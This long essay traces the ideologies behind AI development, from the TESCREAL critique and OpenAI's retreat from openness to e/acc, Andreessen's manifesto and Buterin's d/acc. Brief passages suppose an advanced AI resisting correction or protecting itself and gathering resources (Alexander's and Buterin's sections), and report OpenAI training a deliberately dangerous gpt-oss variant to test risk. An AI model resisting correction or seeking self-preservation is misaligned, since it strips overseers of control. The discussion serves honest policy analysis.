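Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres give a more damaging account of what the two sides share. They coined TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which introduces their 2024 paper, traces the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Torres adds in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that AI's boosters and doomers have common origins in this bundle. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the paper also attacks the goal of AGI itself, a supposedly safe system with no defined application.

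The archive supports Torres's claim of common origins. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and More argued in the same threads, and all three expected minds far beyond human ones and thought a good future would include them. These shared beliefs help explain why today's accelerationists and the people who want AI stopped agree that AI is the most important technology in history, a premise that many other critics of AI companies reject.

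But the messages are equally good evidence that the subscribers did not share one doctrine. They disagreed about whether a superintelligence would be kind, how fast it would arrive and whether anyone should hold it back, which were the questions that mattered for policy. Some people near the movement also did not accept its politics. In an exchange on the blog *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy, Using Democracy to Ensure Technology Benefits Us* (2007), a defender of work on AI risk agreed that followers of Rand were frustratingly common among transhumanists but said he did not share their ideology. Gebru and Torres allow for some of this variety. According to Globaia's summary of their paper, not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views, and many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection.

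With that qualification, the thesis is easier to defend but explains less. It can explain how the ambition to build superhuman AI spread through a small network, but not what any one member wants done about AI. The charge of eugenics needs the most additional argument. In his 1996 principles, More rejects compulsion even for "the good of the whole", whereas the eugenics laws of the early twentieth century relied on it. Gebru and Torres can fairly answer that a wish to produce superior people is troubling even when participation is voluntary. Someone could fully accept that objection to the Extropians' hopes for human enhancement and still agree with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence might kill everyone.

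## OpenAI's promise of openness and its withdrawal

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders argued that advanced AI would be safest if as many people as possible had it. Peter Thiel, who had backed Yudkowsky's institute for a decade, was among the donors. Yudkowsky had dropped his own open-source plan early on, so OpenAI was the first serious trial of the idea that openness makes advanced AI safer. Within weeks its founders agreed privately that they would share less as AI improved, and by 2023 the company would not disclose even the size of its best model.

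### The founding argument

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should therefore develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In June Altman proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called the version of the future that seemed safest.

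The public announcement followed on 11 December. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. They also wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015) quoted this wording in *OpenAI Announced* that day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. The announcement on OpenAI's site (OpenAI, 2015) now ends the sentence at "as possible", without "safely". One critic was already quoting the shorter version on 17 December, so OpenAI probably dropped the word within a week.

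Altman and Musk explained the reasoning in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said that some people wanted many AIs and others a few, and that many was probably better because if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop an occasional bad actor. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but said "it will just be open source and useable by everyone".

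The founders' belief in dispersed power is close to More's hope of power shared among autonomous agents, and Altman's belief that nobody could stop AI resembles May's prediction about encryption. The founders themselves drew a comparison with open-source software. Musk says they wanted "something like a Linux version of AI", in an account of the founding quoted in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023). Their published emails do not mention May, Barlow or More, and show none of the 1990s cyberlibertarians' hostility to government. Altman promised in his first message to "aggressively support all regulation". The founders wanted dispersed power to exist alongside the state.

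### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog was popular among rationalists, responded six days after the announcement. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) wrote that if anyone could control the first superintelligence, even Dr. Evil, that would be better than he expected. He worried more about a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests and is therefore faster. In his argument, Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join her and give her a lead. If she publishes her work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on the AI while she is still testing.

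How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves. Alexander accepted that if AI passes human ability slowly, there will be many roughly equal systems and time to adjust them. The main question would then be who controls them, and OpenAI's plan would make sense. But he thought a sudden jump was more likely. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but hominids took only tens of thousands more to build nuclear weapons. He suggested that once researchers had the basic principles, they might get from a cow's intelligence to a human's mostly by adding more simulated neurons. In that case, there would be almost no period in which everybody "has" an AI.

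The case for openness also depends on whether people can control the AI that results. Programs follow their instructions, which often differ from what the programmer meant. Google can fix its maps when they send a driver towards a cliff, but a machine cleverer than its makers might resist being fixed. Tests on a weak system may also reveal little about a strong one, which has many more options. If control is this hard, time for testing is valuable, and openness leaves developers with less of it.

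Alexander then asked what harm openness was supposed to prevent. He argued that if AI develops slowly, competitors and antitrust law can deal with a monopolist, much as they dealt with Microsoft. If it develops so fast that its owner can overpower a government, Dr. Evil becomes a real danger and the research should not be shared with him. This is a good dilemma, but it omits an intermediate case, where AI stays controllable and over several years gives one company or state an advantage that nobody can reverse. Alexander trusted the American government to restrain companies but said little about what would restrain a government that had the AI itself, which is the question a cypherpunk would have asked first.

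Alexander has since withdrawn part of the objection. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he explains that he had pictured AI as algorithms that could leak, because he did not yet know how much computing power training would take. Someone who downloads a model today can use it but usually cannot afford to build a better one. He is now neutral about open weights.

### The plan to share less

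On 2 January 2016, soon after Alexander's essay appeared, a correspondent whose name is withheld in the court records sent it to Musk, warning that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that the essay concerned a sudden takeoff in which safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. In that case, he wrote, openness would help someone unscrupulous who had a lot of hardware. He thought it would "make sense to start being less open" as the laboratory came nearer to building AI. He added that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

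Sutskever added that sharing everything was still right in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI (2024) quoted the email to show that Musk had known the plan, it ended the quotation in the main text just before those words. They give a self-interested reason for the early openness, since OpenAI was competing with Google for researchers who wanted to publish.

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, described the same incentive. Young researchers publish to build a reputation, so a laboratory that wants to hire the best of them has reason to be open whether or not it cares about the public. Bostrom expected openness to do good on balance in the near term, because software costs almost nothing to copy and more people could use it. He thought a general rule of openness might weaken the incentive to invest in research over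 a somewhat longer period, though a single laboratory's choice to publish more would probably speed progress.

Bostrom distinguished two long-term problems. The control problem is getting an AI to do what its designers intend, and the political problem is getting its owners to use it for the common good. He argued that openness makes the race to develop AI closer, which makes the control problem harder to solve. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of the system works, or makes the AI run a hundred times slower. A developer far ahead can accept the delay or the slower speed, but in a close race it would lose the lead to a less careful competitor. Bostrom also doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would restrain one another. Systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw, and a balance of power among AIs need not protect humans, just as competition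 among *Homo sapiens* did not protect the other hominids.

Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI, but Bostrom showed that the effect depends on whether ideas or computing power are scarce. In a simple model, a lone researcher working for *y* years finds any one key idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), where *r* is the rate at which ideas arrive. A team of *n* finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). If AI needs *k* ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the individual to find them all. With *ry* = 0.1, a team of ten is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed if AI needs one idea, and about 290 times as likely if it needs three. If everyone publishes, each group has to find only the last idea, so small groups have a better chance. But if computing power is scarce, published ideas are most useful to those who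 already own the computers.

Bostrom suggested that a laboratory might start open and close later, which would capture the early benefits of openness and avoid the later danger. But he noted that if the laboratory can reverse its openness, outsiders cannot treat it as a credible promise to share advanced AI. Sutskever and Musk had privately agreed on the same strategy of starting open and closing later.

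Safety researchers did not all side with Alexander. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement within the field and thought people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values. Openness about safety methods was less controversial, and Bostrom considered it almost unambiguously good.

OpenAI's public language moved towards Sutskever's reading. In March 2016 Brockman prepared, and Musk approved, an answer to a *Wired* fact-checker explaining that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology but would give away "all the benefits" of its research. On an early mission page, OpenAI likewise promised to distribute AGI's benefits widely but did not promise to distribute AGI itself. OpenAI made the change explicit in its Charter of April 2018. It still published most of its research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this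 in future, and it committed to sharing more work on safety, policy and standards.

### GPT-2

Ten months later, on 14 February 2019, OpenAI put the policy into practice when it announced GPT-2, a model that continued any text it was given. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It released a version with 124 million parameters that day, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November.

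By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, so the final increase in size made little difference to credibility. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but this demonstrated only potential misuse. In August, two graduate students at Brown University had released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, which they built using about $50,000 worth of computing.

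The students' copy supports the old cypherpunk argument that withholding code achieves little once others know how to write it. It also shows the argument's limit, because two students with cloud credits could afford $50,000 but not the cost of later models. The lack of harm is little evidence about whether Alexander's fear was justified, since GPT-2 often became incoherent after a few paragraphs and nobody needed nine months to keep it under control. The episode was a reasonable rehearsal, and Levy, interviewed years later in cncentrate's *North Star Interview*, traced OpenAI's caution about releases back to it. By then OpenAI preferred to let many people use a model and find its weaknesses without releasing the model itself.

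### The lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and sued the company in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its mission. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), when the trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, his lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that OpenAI was "no longer open source" and that Microsoft would control much of its intellectual property through licences. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt replied that there was no record of a promise to Musk to "open-source everything", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Altman's remarks to Levy came close to such a promise, but he was speaking to a journalist, not to Musk. The founding certificate committed OpenAI only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". KTVU's *Live updates* from the closing arguments record Altman's statement that OpenAI publicly removed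 the open-source mission in 2022. Another OpenAI lawyer pointed out that Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, as a business.

Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 18 May the jury found, after two hours, that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. The jury's role was advisory, but DW reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its unanimous verdict and dismissed the claims. The verdict form covered only the deadline, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had promised openness or broken its word.

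### Safety or money

The documents show that the founders had a safety reason for limiting openness before they had anything to sell. In June 2015 Altman already expected to discuss which work to open-source, and in November he proposed requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Sutskever also gave a safety reason in his email. These messages were not written for the public, and they are evidence against the view that OpenAI invented its safety worries later to protect its profits.

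In 2017 the founders calculated that AGI would need billions of dollars' worth of computing a year. This was Bostrom's second case, in which free ideas favour whoever owns the computers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, publishing its research might help Google "for free". The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit arm but not on who should run it. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they feared a structure in which he could become a dictator. According to a timeline from OpenAI, the others rejected his demand for majority ownership and absolute control, and in March 2019 set up a company that capped investors' returns.

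From then on, the commercial reasons were at least as visible. OpenAI offered GPT-3, its 2020 model, only as a paid service. It explained that sales would fund its research, that few others could afford to run such a large model, and that a service let it cut off people who misused the model. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told The Verge that month that competition was the more important reason for the moment, and that the early policy of openness had been wrong.

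The safety and commercial motives are hard to separate, because in Bostrom's analysis a careful developer's lead is a safety measure. A company that sees itself as Dr. Good can defend almost any trade secret this way. The defence works only if the company uses its lead to take precautions, and OpenAI's record on this is mixed. It tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, but during those months it launched ChatGPT and set off the race that secrecy was supposed to control. Safety is probably why the founders never meant to stay fully open, and commercial pressure is probably the main reason OpenAI closed as early and as completely as it did.

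Competition later pushed OpenAI back towards openness. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. On 5 August it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk. OpenAI kept its best models closed. That month, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) criticised OpenAI and Meta for holding back, and warned of a "digital feudalism" in which users cannot inspect or change the systems they depend on. Eleven months later OpenAI signed the industry's letter in support of open weights.

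## Effective accelerationism, the Techno-Optimist Manifesto and Buterin's alternative

OpenAI's founders wanted many people to have AI because they feared what a single owner might do with it. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among people who considered fear of AI the bigger problem. They met on Twitter Spaces, live audio rooms on the network now called X. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a later conversation there, a user called Beff Jezos recalls that he had worked in physics, opened some anonymous accounts and met bayeslord and a few other users who liked to talk about the meaning of life. They bonded by mocking effective altruists, AI safety and what he calls the "hallmonitor complex", people who seek to control how others live.

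Jezos announced the movement in a tweet in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the replies as a mix of approval, criticism and puzzlement, with several users asking what e/acc was. The name plays on effective altruism, and "accelerationism" was already the name of an older school of philosophy. On 10 July the founders published their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). In his introduction to an interview with Jezos, the investor Joe Lonsdale presents e/acc as a cultural counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements".

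As Studio Dirt notes, e/acc calls itself leaderless, but Jezos was its most recognisable figure. He had about 67,000 followers when Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, a start-up designing chips that compute with the random motion of electrons.

The company's name suggests that Verdon knew of the Extropians. Giulio Prisco, a veteran of their mailing list, writes in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that e/acc is about everything the list used to discuss, and that its "radically libertarian slant" suits him. This shows that e/acc appealed to an old Extropian, but not that the list produced it. The founding notes name other sources: the physicist Jeremy England, the philosopher Nick Land, and the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who wants online communities to found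 new states.

### The argument from thermodynamics

The notes contain two arguments. They rest on different premises, and a reader can accept either one alone.

The first starts from "dissipative adaptation", England's proposal that matter continually supplied with energy from outside tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat. Beff Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. In their view, living things copy themselves because more copies use more energy, and intelligence evolved because it helps them find more. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards the meta-organisms most useful to civilisation.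 Civilisations that capture more energy should therefore prevail. E/acc's stated aim is to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

The word "exponentially" comes from a result by the physicist Gavin Crooks. For a system in contact with a heat bath,

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Δ*S*/*k*),

where Δ*S* is the total entropy that a process produces and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces much entropy is vastly more likely than the same process running backwards, which is why nobody sees a broken egg reassemble itself. But the formula compares a process with its own reversal. It doesn't compare a future of machines spreading among the stars with a future of bacteria. England did derive a comparison between different outcomes, and dissipation is only one term in it. The result also depends on how easily the system can reach each outcome and how much the dissipation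 varies from one path to another.

Heat is a poor measure of civilisation. A wildfire releases a forest's stored energy far faster than the living forest does, and a nuclear war would do the same to a city.

Even if the physics were right, it would not by itself show that people should want growth, because, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, a description of how things are does not establish how they ought to be. A reader commenting on the founding notes made the same point with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the will of the universe is that her nutrients return to the soil. The argument also has a problem similar to the one Golumbia found in people who said both that governments could not regulate networks and that they must not. If thermodynamics guarantees growth, nobody needs to campaign for it, but if regulators can prevent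 growth, e/acc's supporters need to give some other reason to want it.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord do hint at a better reason in their notes. They write that "in order to maintain" life and intelligence, people should look for energy beyond the solar system and for minds that can run on something other than flesh. This argument starts from a value most people share and treats growth as a means to it. It avoids Hume's objection, but it no longer supports the conclusion that AI should advance as fast as possible. Speed helps only if the resulting machines preserve what people care about, and AI safety researchers worry that they may not.

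The notes answer that question confidently but with little argument. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist, and he and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life. They dismiss the worry that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings, saying that evolution would put such machines at a disadvantage. Their reason is an assumption that consciousness appears naturally once a mind is large and complex enough. Yudkowsky made a similar assumption in 1996, when he trusted that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover the right goals, but he later abandoned it.

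*Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, defends Verdon against the charge that he would accept human extinction. It points out that he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This is a fair defence of his character, but it relies on a moral judgement that does not come from thermodynamics. The post also argues that the two sides really disagree about whether markets make AI serve people without anyone planning it, which is the subject of the second argument.

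### The argument from dispersed knowledge

This is the reasoning behind More's "spontaneous order", and the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic version in 1945. In his example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without needing to know why. Verdon and bayeslord don't name Hayek in the notes, but they make a similar argument in the language of control engineering. They say regulators see only part of society, through information that is out of date and distorted by the time it reaches them, and rely on simple models of a chaotic system. Even with total surveillance, rules that humans can understand would be too crude to steer society. They add that a hierarchy is fragile because a corrupt person at the top corrupts everything below.

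Verdon and bayeslord also draw on biology to argue that regulation slows improvement by making firms more alike. In its simplest form, R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection is that a population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. If one group of firms grows at 1 per cent a year and an equally large group grows at 3 per cent, the average growth rate is 2 per cent and the variance is (0.01)² = 0.0001. The average therefore rises at first by 0.01 of a percentage point a year, as the faster group comes to make up more of the total. If every firm grew at 2 per cent, the variance would be zero and selection could not raise the average.

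This argument is much better than the first, and it explains a good deal about why planned economies failed. It has two weak points when applied to dangerous AI. The first is that a price reflects a cost only if someone in the transaction bears it. Hayek accepted this in *The Road to Serfdom*, where he gave deforestation and factory smoke as cases in which the harm falls on outsiders and prices cannot replace regulation. An AI company that took a small chance of killing everyone would impose the same kind of cost on a larger scale.

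The other weak point is in Fisher's theorem. Selection improves a population by removing failures, so it needs survivors. It works well on restaurants because a bad one can close while the others stay open. But if one failed experiment can destroy the whole population, more variety brings more danger as well as more improvement. Selection also uses up the variety it depends on. In the example above, the faster firms eventually take over completely, and variance falls to zero. A market that ends with one dominant AI company has lost the variety that Verdon and bayeslord value in markets.

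Regulators may still know as little as the argument assumes. They may well write bad rules for AI, and a rule that depends on a forecast of the whole economy will probably fail. But many useful rules need no such forecast, including those that governments used to remove lead from petrol.

### Andreessen's manifesto and the texts of the 1990s

Marc Andreessen gave e/acc a much larger audience. He helped write Mosaic, the first popular web browser, co-founded Netscape in 1994, and now runs the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, with Ben Horowitz. By March 2023 he was talking with e/acc's founders under his Twitter name, "pmarca". *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October 2023, lists 56 "patron saints", beginning with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord.

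Much of the manifesto restates cyberlibertarian arguments from the mid-1990s. Andreessen makes the same case against central planning as the Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age, but he cites Hayek by name and says all real information is "on the edges", with the people closest to the buyer. The Magna Carta treated cyberspace as the new American frontier, and Andreessen likewise writes that the technological frontier is "wide open" although the physical one has closed. His list of patron saints includes Frederick Jackson Turner, the historian who explained the American character by its frontier. Barlow promised a world that anyone could enter "without privilege or prejudice" of race or birth, and Andreessen similarly writes that technology is open to people of any race, religion or politics, and that anyone with a cheap laptop can take part. Both men also oppose censorship of speech.

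The list of saints is evidence that some of this resemblance comes from influence. It includes George Gilder; Louis Rossetto and Kevin Kelly, who launched *Wired* magazine; Stewart Brand, whose *Whole Earth Catalog* linked the counterculture to computing; David Friedman, whom More recommended to the Extropians; and Ray Kurzweil. It also includes John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, but not Rand herself. The economists Hayek and Schumpeter are on the list too, but they are weaker evidence, because Andreessen could have read them without the influence of 1990s cyberlibertarians.

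Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" does not mention Barlow, May or Hughes. It also never mentions encryption or privacy, which was Hughes's central concern. The omission is odd because Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which built encryption into its browser and had to sell a version with weaker encryption abroad under American export rules.

Suspicion of large companies has mostly gone too. Andreessen names monopolies and cartels among his enemies, but he also writes that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels", which implies that nobody else needs to act against them. Even the Magna Carta kept a role for antitrust law. The history of Netscape, which Andreessen co-founded, is evidence against his claim. When Microsoft used its control of Windows to push Netscape's browser aside, Netscape pressed the government to act. The Justice Department's 1998 antitrust suit was largely about Microsoft's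 treatment of Netscape.

Andreessen also sees more value in the state than Barlow or May did. He wants America and its allies to be economically, culturally and militarily strong, and sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. But he opposes the state as planner and regulator. He says a campaign to demoralise society has run for sixty years under names including "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". He calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, "a form of murder".

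Andreessen insists that techno-optimism is not a political philosophy and that he is not a utopian. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) disputes both claims and is plainly right about the first, because a text that names socialism, bureaucracy and the precautionary principle as enemies is taking political positions. The Magna Carta was more open about its politics, since it specified which laws Congress should change.

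### What comes from Nick Land

The least familiar element in both texts comes from Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Like Barlow and Gilder, he wrote about computers, but he approached them through French theory and science fiction. In his 1994 essay "Meltdown", a "technocapital singularity" captures the Earth and "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Markets and machines drive each other on, consuming humans as material.

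Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's manifesto both draw openly on Land. Beff Jezos and bayeslord use the phrase "technocapital singularity" for the limit towards which civilisation is accelerating, and in a footnote they credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Andreessen credits him with the "techno-capital machine", the engine that combines markets with technology. But Andreessen reverses Land's meaning by claiming that the machine "works for us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is.

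Andreessen cites the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. He concludes that a free market guarantees high employment at any level of technology. The principle shows that some trade will be worthwhile, but not that the weaker party will earn enough to pay for food and housing, whose prices machines may also bid up by competing for land and energy. Verdon expects intelligence to leave the human body behind, which puts him closer to Land than Andreessen is.

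Land later rejected democracy in "The Dark Enlightenment", a series of essays from 2012 that drew on the blogger Curtis Yarvin. Andreessen's list also includes Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who wrote the Futurist manifesto of 1909 and later helped found Mussolini's movement. Andreessen paraphrases a passage of that manifesto about beauty and struggle, replacing poetry with technology.

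### Whether e/acc is authoritarian, and whether it is typical

Techdirt, a technology news site that has defended internet freedom since the 1990s and shares many of Barlow's commitments, calls e/acc authoritarian. Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication, ran a related argument that e/acc and its opponents in AI safety are branches of one Silicon Valley ideology, and that both lead to authoritarianism.

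Read literally, the founding texts don't support the charge of authoritarianism. Verdon and bayeslord attack surveillance and top-down control, and Andreessen lists authoritarianism among his enemies. A better criticism is that Verdon and bayeslord's notes give no role to voting. They imagine, in a footnote, an archipelago of "network states" that compete for members and capital until the best forms of government emerge, so a person's only remedy against a bad one is to leave. Leaving would not help people who dislike what AI companies are doing to the whole world. Andreessen calls experts "unelected" and "unaccountable" but does not apply the same test to investors. These omissions show indifference to democracy, but to call them authoritarian, a critic must also argue that unregulated companies would end up ruling people. That may happen, but the manifesto doesn't show that Andreessen wants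 it.

Technology founders as a group may not share the manifesto's politics. A few years before it appeared, the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed more than 600 founders and chief executives of technology companies for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), and compared them with campaign donors and the general public. The founders were liberal on redistribution, social questions, trade and immigration. About four in five favoured universal health care even if it meant higher taxes, and only about a quarter wanted a government that did nothing beyond defence and policing. But they were much more conservative than other Democrats about regulating business, and most wanted trade unions to have less influence.

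So founders typically shared Andreessen's hostility to regulators but not May's hope for the end of the state. The survey is a limited guide to the present because Broockman and colleagues collected their answers in 2017, before e/acc existed and before several prominent investors moved towards Donald Trump. They also did not ask about dangerous AI, which a founder might reasonably want regulated more strictly than taxis. Founders can resent employment law without sharing e/acc's belief in the will of the universe.

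### e/acc in 2026

By 2026 e/acc has grown from a social media novelty into a set of attitudes with influential supporters. Verdon still runs Extropic. On 1 January, Andreessen's firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast about the essay. The firm also spends heavily on elections that will decide how governments regulate AI. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner there, became a White House adviser on AI. These connections gave accelerationists access to power, though the firm's investments would have given it reason to oppose AI regulation even without e/acc.

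The firm also broadcast the movement's main internal argument. In a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin on whether anyone can steer acceleration and whether AI should slow down. a16z reposted the debate for a wider audience on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Both men supported open source and decentralisation but disagreed about whether those are enough.

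### Buterin's defensive acceleration

The cypherpunks' influence on Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, is unusually clear. Ethereum's white paper discusses Wei Dai's b-money and Nick Szabo's smart contracts. The smallest unit of Ethereum's currency, the wei, is named after Dai, and larger units are named after Szabo and Hal Finney. Buterin also donates to AI safety work. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responded to Andreessen's manifesto six weeks after it appeared, and in it Buterin thanked both Krishnan and Nate Soares, who leads Yudkowsky's institute, for their comments.

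Buterin agrees with e/acc that delaying technology does great harm, that gains in life expectancy show how much good technology has done, and that American drug regulators are far too slow. But he rejects the idea of an inexorable techno-capital machine, and thinks the direction of technology depends on what people decide to build. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades in which people worried about the climate and paid for research.

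AI worries Buterin more than other inventions because it is a new kind of mind that may surpass the human one. He thinks it could kill everyone, since a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself. Even a kind superintelligence might keep people as pets. He also fears governments, as cypherpunks do. Old empires could not watch everybody, so distant subjects had some freedom in practice. If AI analyzed surveillance data and robots replaced soldiers who might refuse orders, a small elite could rule a country permanently.

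Buterin's alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He argues that some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier, and that people should speed up the defensive ones, especially those that work without a powerful authority. He also believes that politics is freer where defence is easy. Switzerland, for example, could manage with a weak central government partly because it had mountains, while open steppes favoured conquerors.

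Buterin sorts defences into four kinds. Physical defence includes local supplies of power and food that keep people alive when trade breaks down. Biological defence means better ventilation, virus detection in sewage, and vaccines that laboratories anywhere can make from published instructions. Cyber defence covers secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove one fact, such as that she holds a valid passport, without revealing anything else, including who she is. Information defence helps people judge what is true. His favourite example is Community Notes on X, which displays a correction only when users who normally disagree with each other rate it helpful. He argues that a secure internet gives governments less excuse to invade privacy in pursuit of hackers, and that clean air gives them less need for compulsory measures in a pandemic.

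Buterin's d/acc restores much of what Andreessen dropped, including the central place of privacy and a distrust of companies as well as states. He calls it a more pragmatic relative of techno-libertarianism that accepts some government intervention now to prevent much worse losses of freedom later. He also acknowledges that effective altruists had the underlying idea first and called it differential technology development.

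Superintelligence is hard to fit into Buterin's scheme. He considers a single international project to build it, but doubts that people would trust one. In nine small polls on social media, he had asked whether respondents would prefer one body to monopolise advanced AI for ten years or everyone to wait ten years for it. A majority chose delay in all nine, whichever company, government or international body he named as the monopolist. His followers are not a random sample, but the consistency is interesting because many of them presumably like technology.

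The opposite plan is to have many competing AIs that keep one another in check, as Altman hoped in 2015. Buterin doubts this too, because of his experience with Ethereum. Its developers worked to stop any one program from dominating the network, and the leading program's share fell from over 70 per cent to under 45 per cent, but this took constant deliberate effort. An AI that can improve itself might pull ahead before anyone could restore the balance. Buterin instead favours tools that keep people closely involved, then links between brains and computers, and eventually perhaps minds that are part human and part machine. This is the most speculative part of the essay, and it makes him look more like an Extropian than his politics do.

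When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, interviewed Buterin, it remarked that the essay had pleased people who agreed on little else. The investor Entrepreneur First set up a programme for defensive start-ups. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) liked how the essay combined aims that people usually treat as opposed, but observed that Buterin had not specified how markets would have to change to reward defensive work. For example, a filter that protects everyone in a building earns its maker less than the protection is worth. Buterin has since put much effort into new ways of paying for such public goods.

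### Liability and the pause button

AI safety researchers raised a more urgent objection, that defences take decades to build and strong AI might be three years away. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, called this the most compelling criticism he had received, and accepted that slowing dangerous technology might be necessary, as well as speeding up the good. He remained wary of regulation because rules tied to the cost of training a model, as in California's failed bill SB 1047, go out of date quickly, and because governments usually exempt their armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

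His first proposal was liability, which lets people who are harmed sue those responsible. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does and, if liable, would demand tools they can control. Where users cannot pay or cannot be identified, the companies that run or develop the model could be liable instead. He also suggested making owners liable for equipment that a rogue AI hacks and uses to do catastrophic harm, so that everyone with a vulnerable laboratory or server has a reason to secure it.

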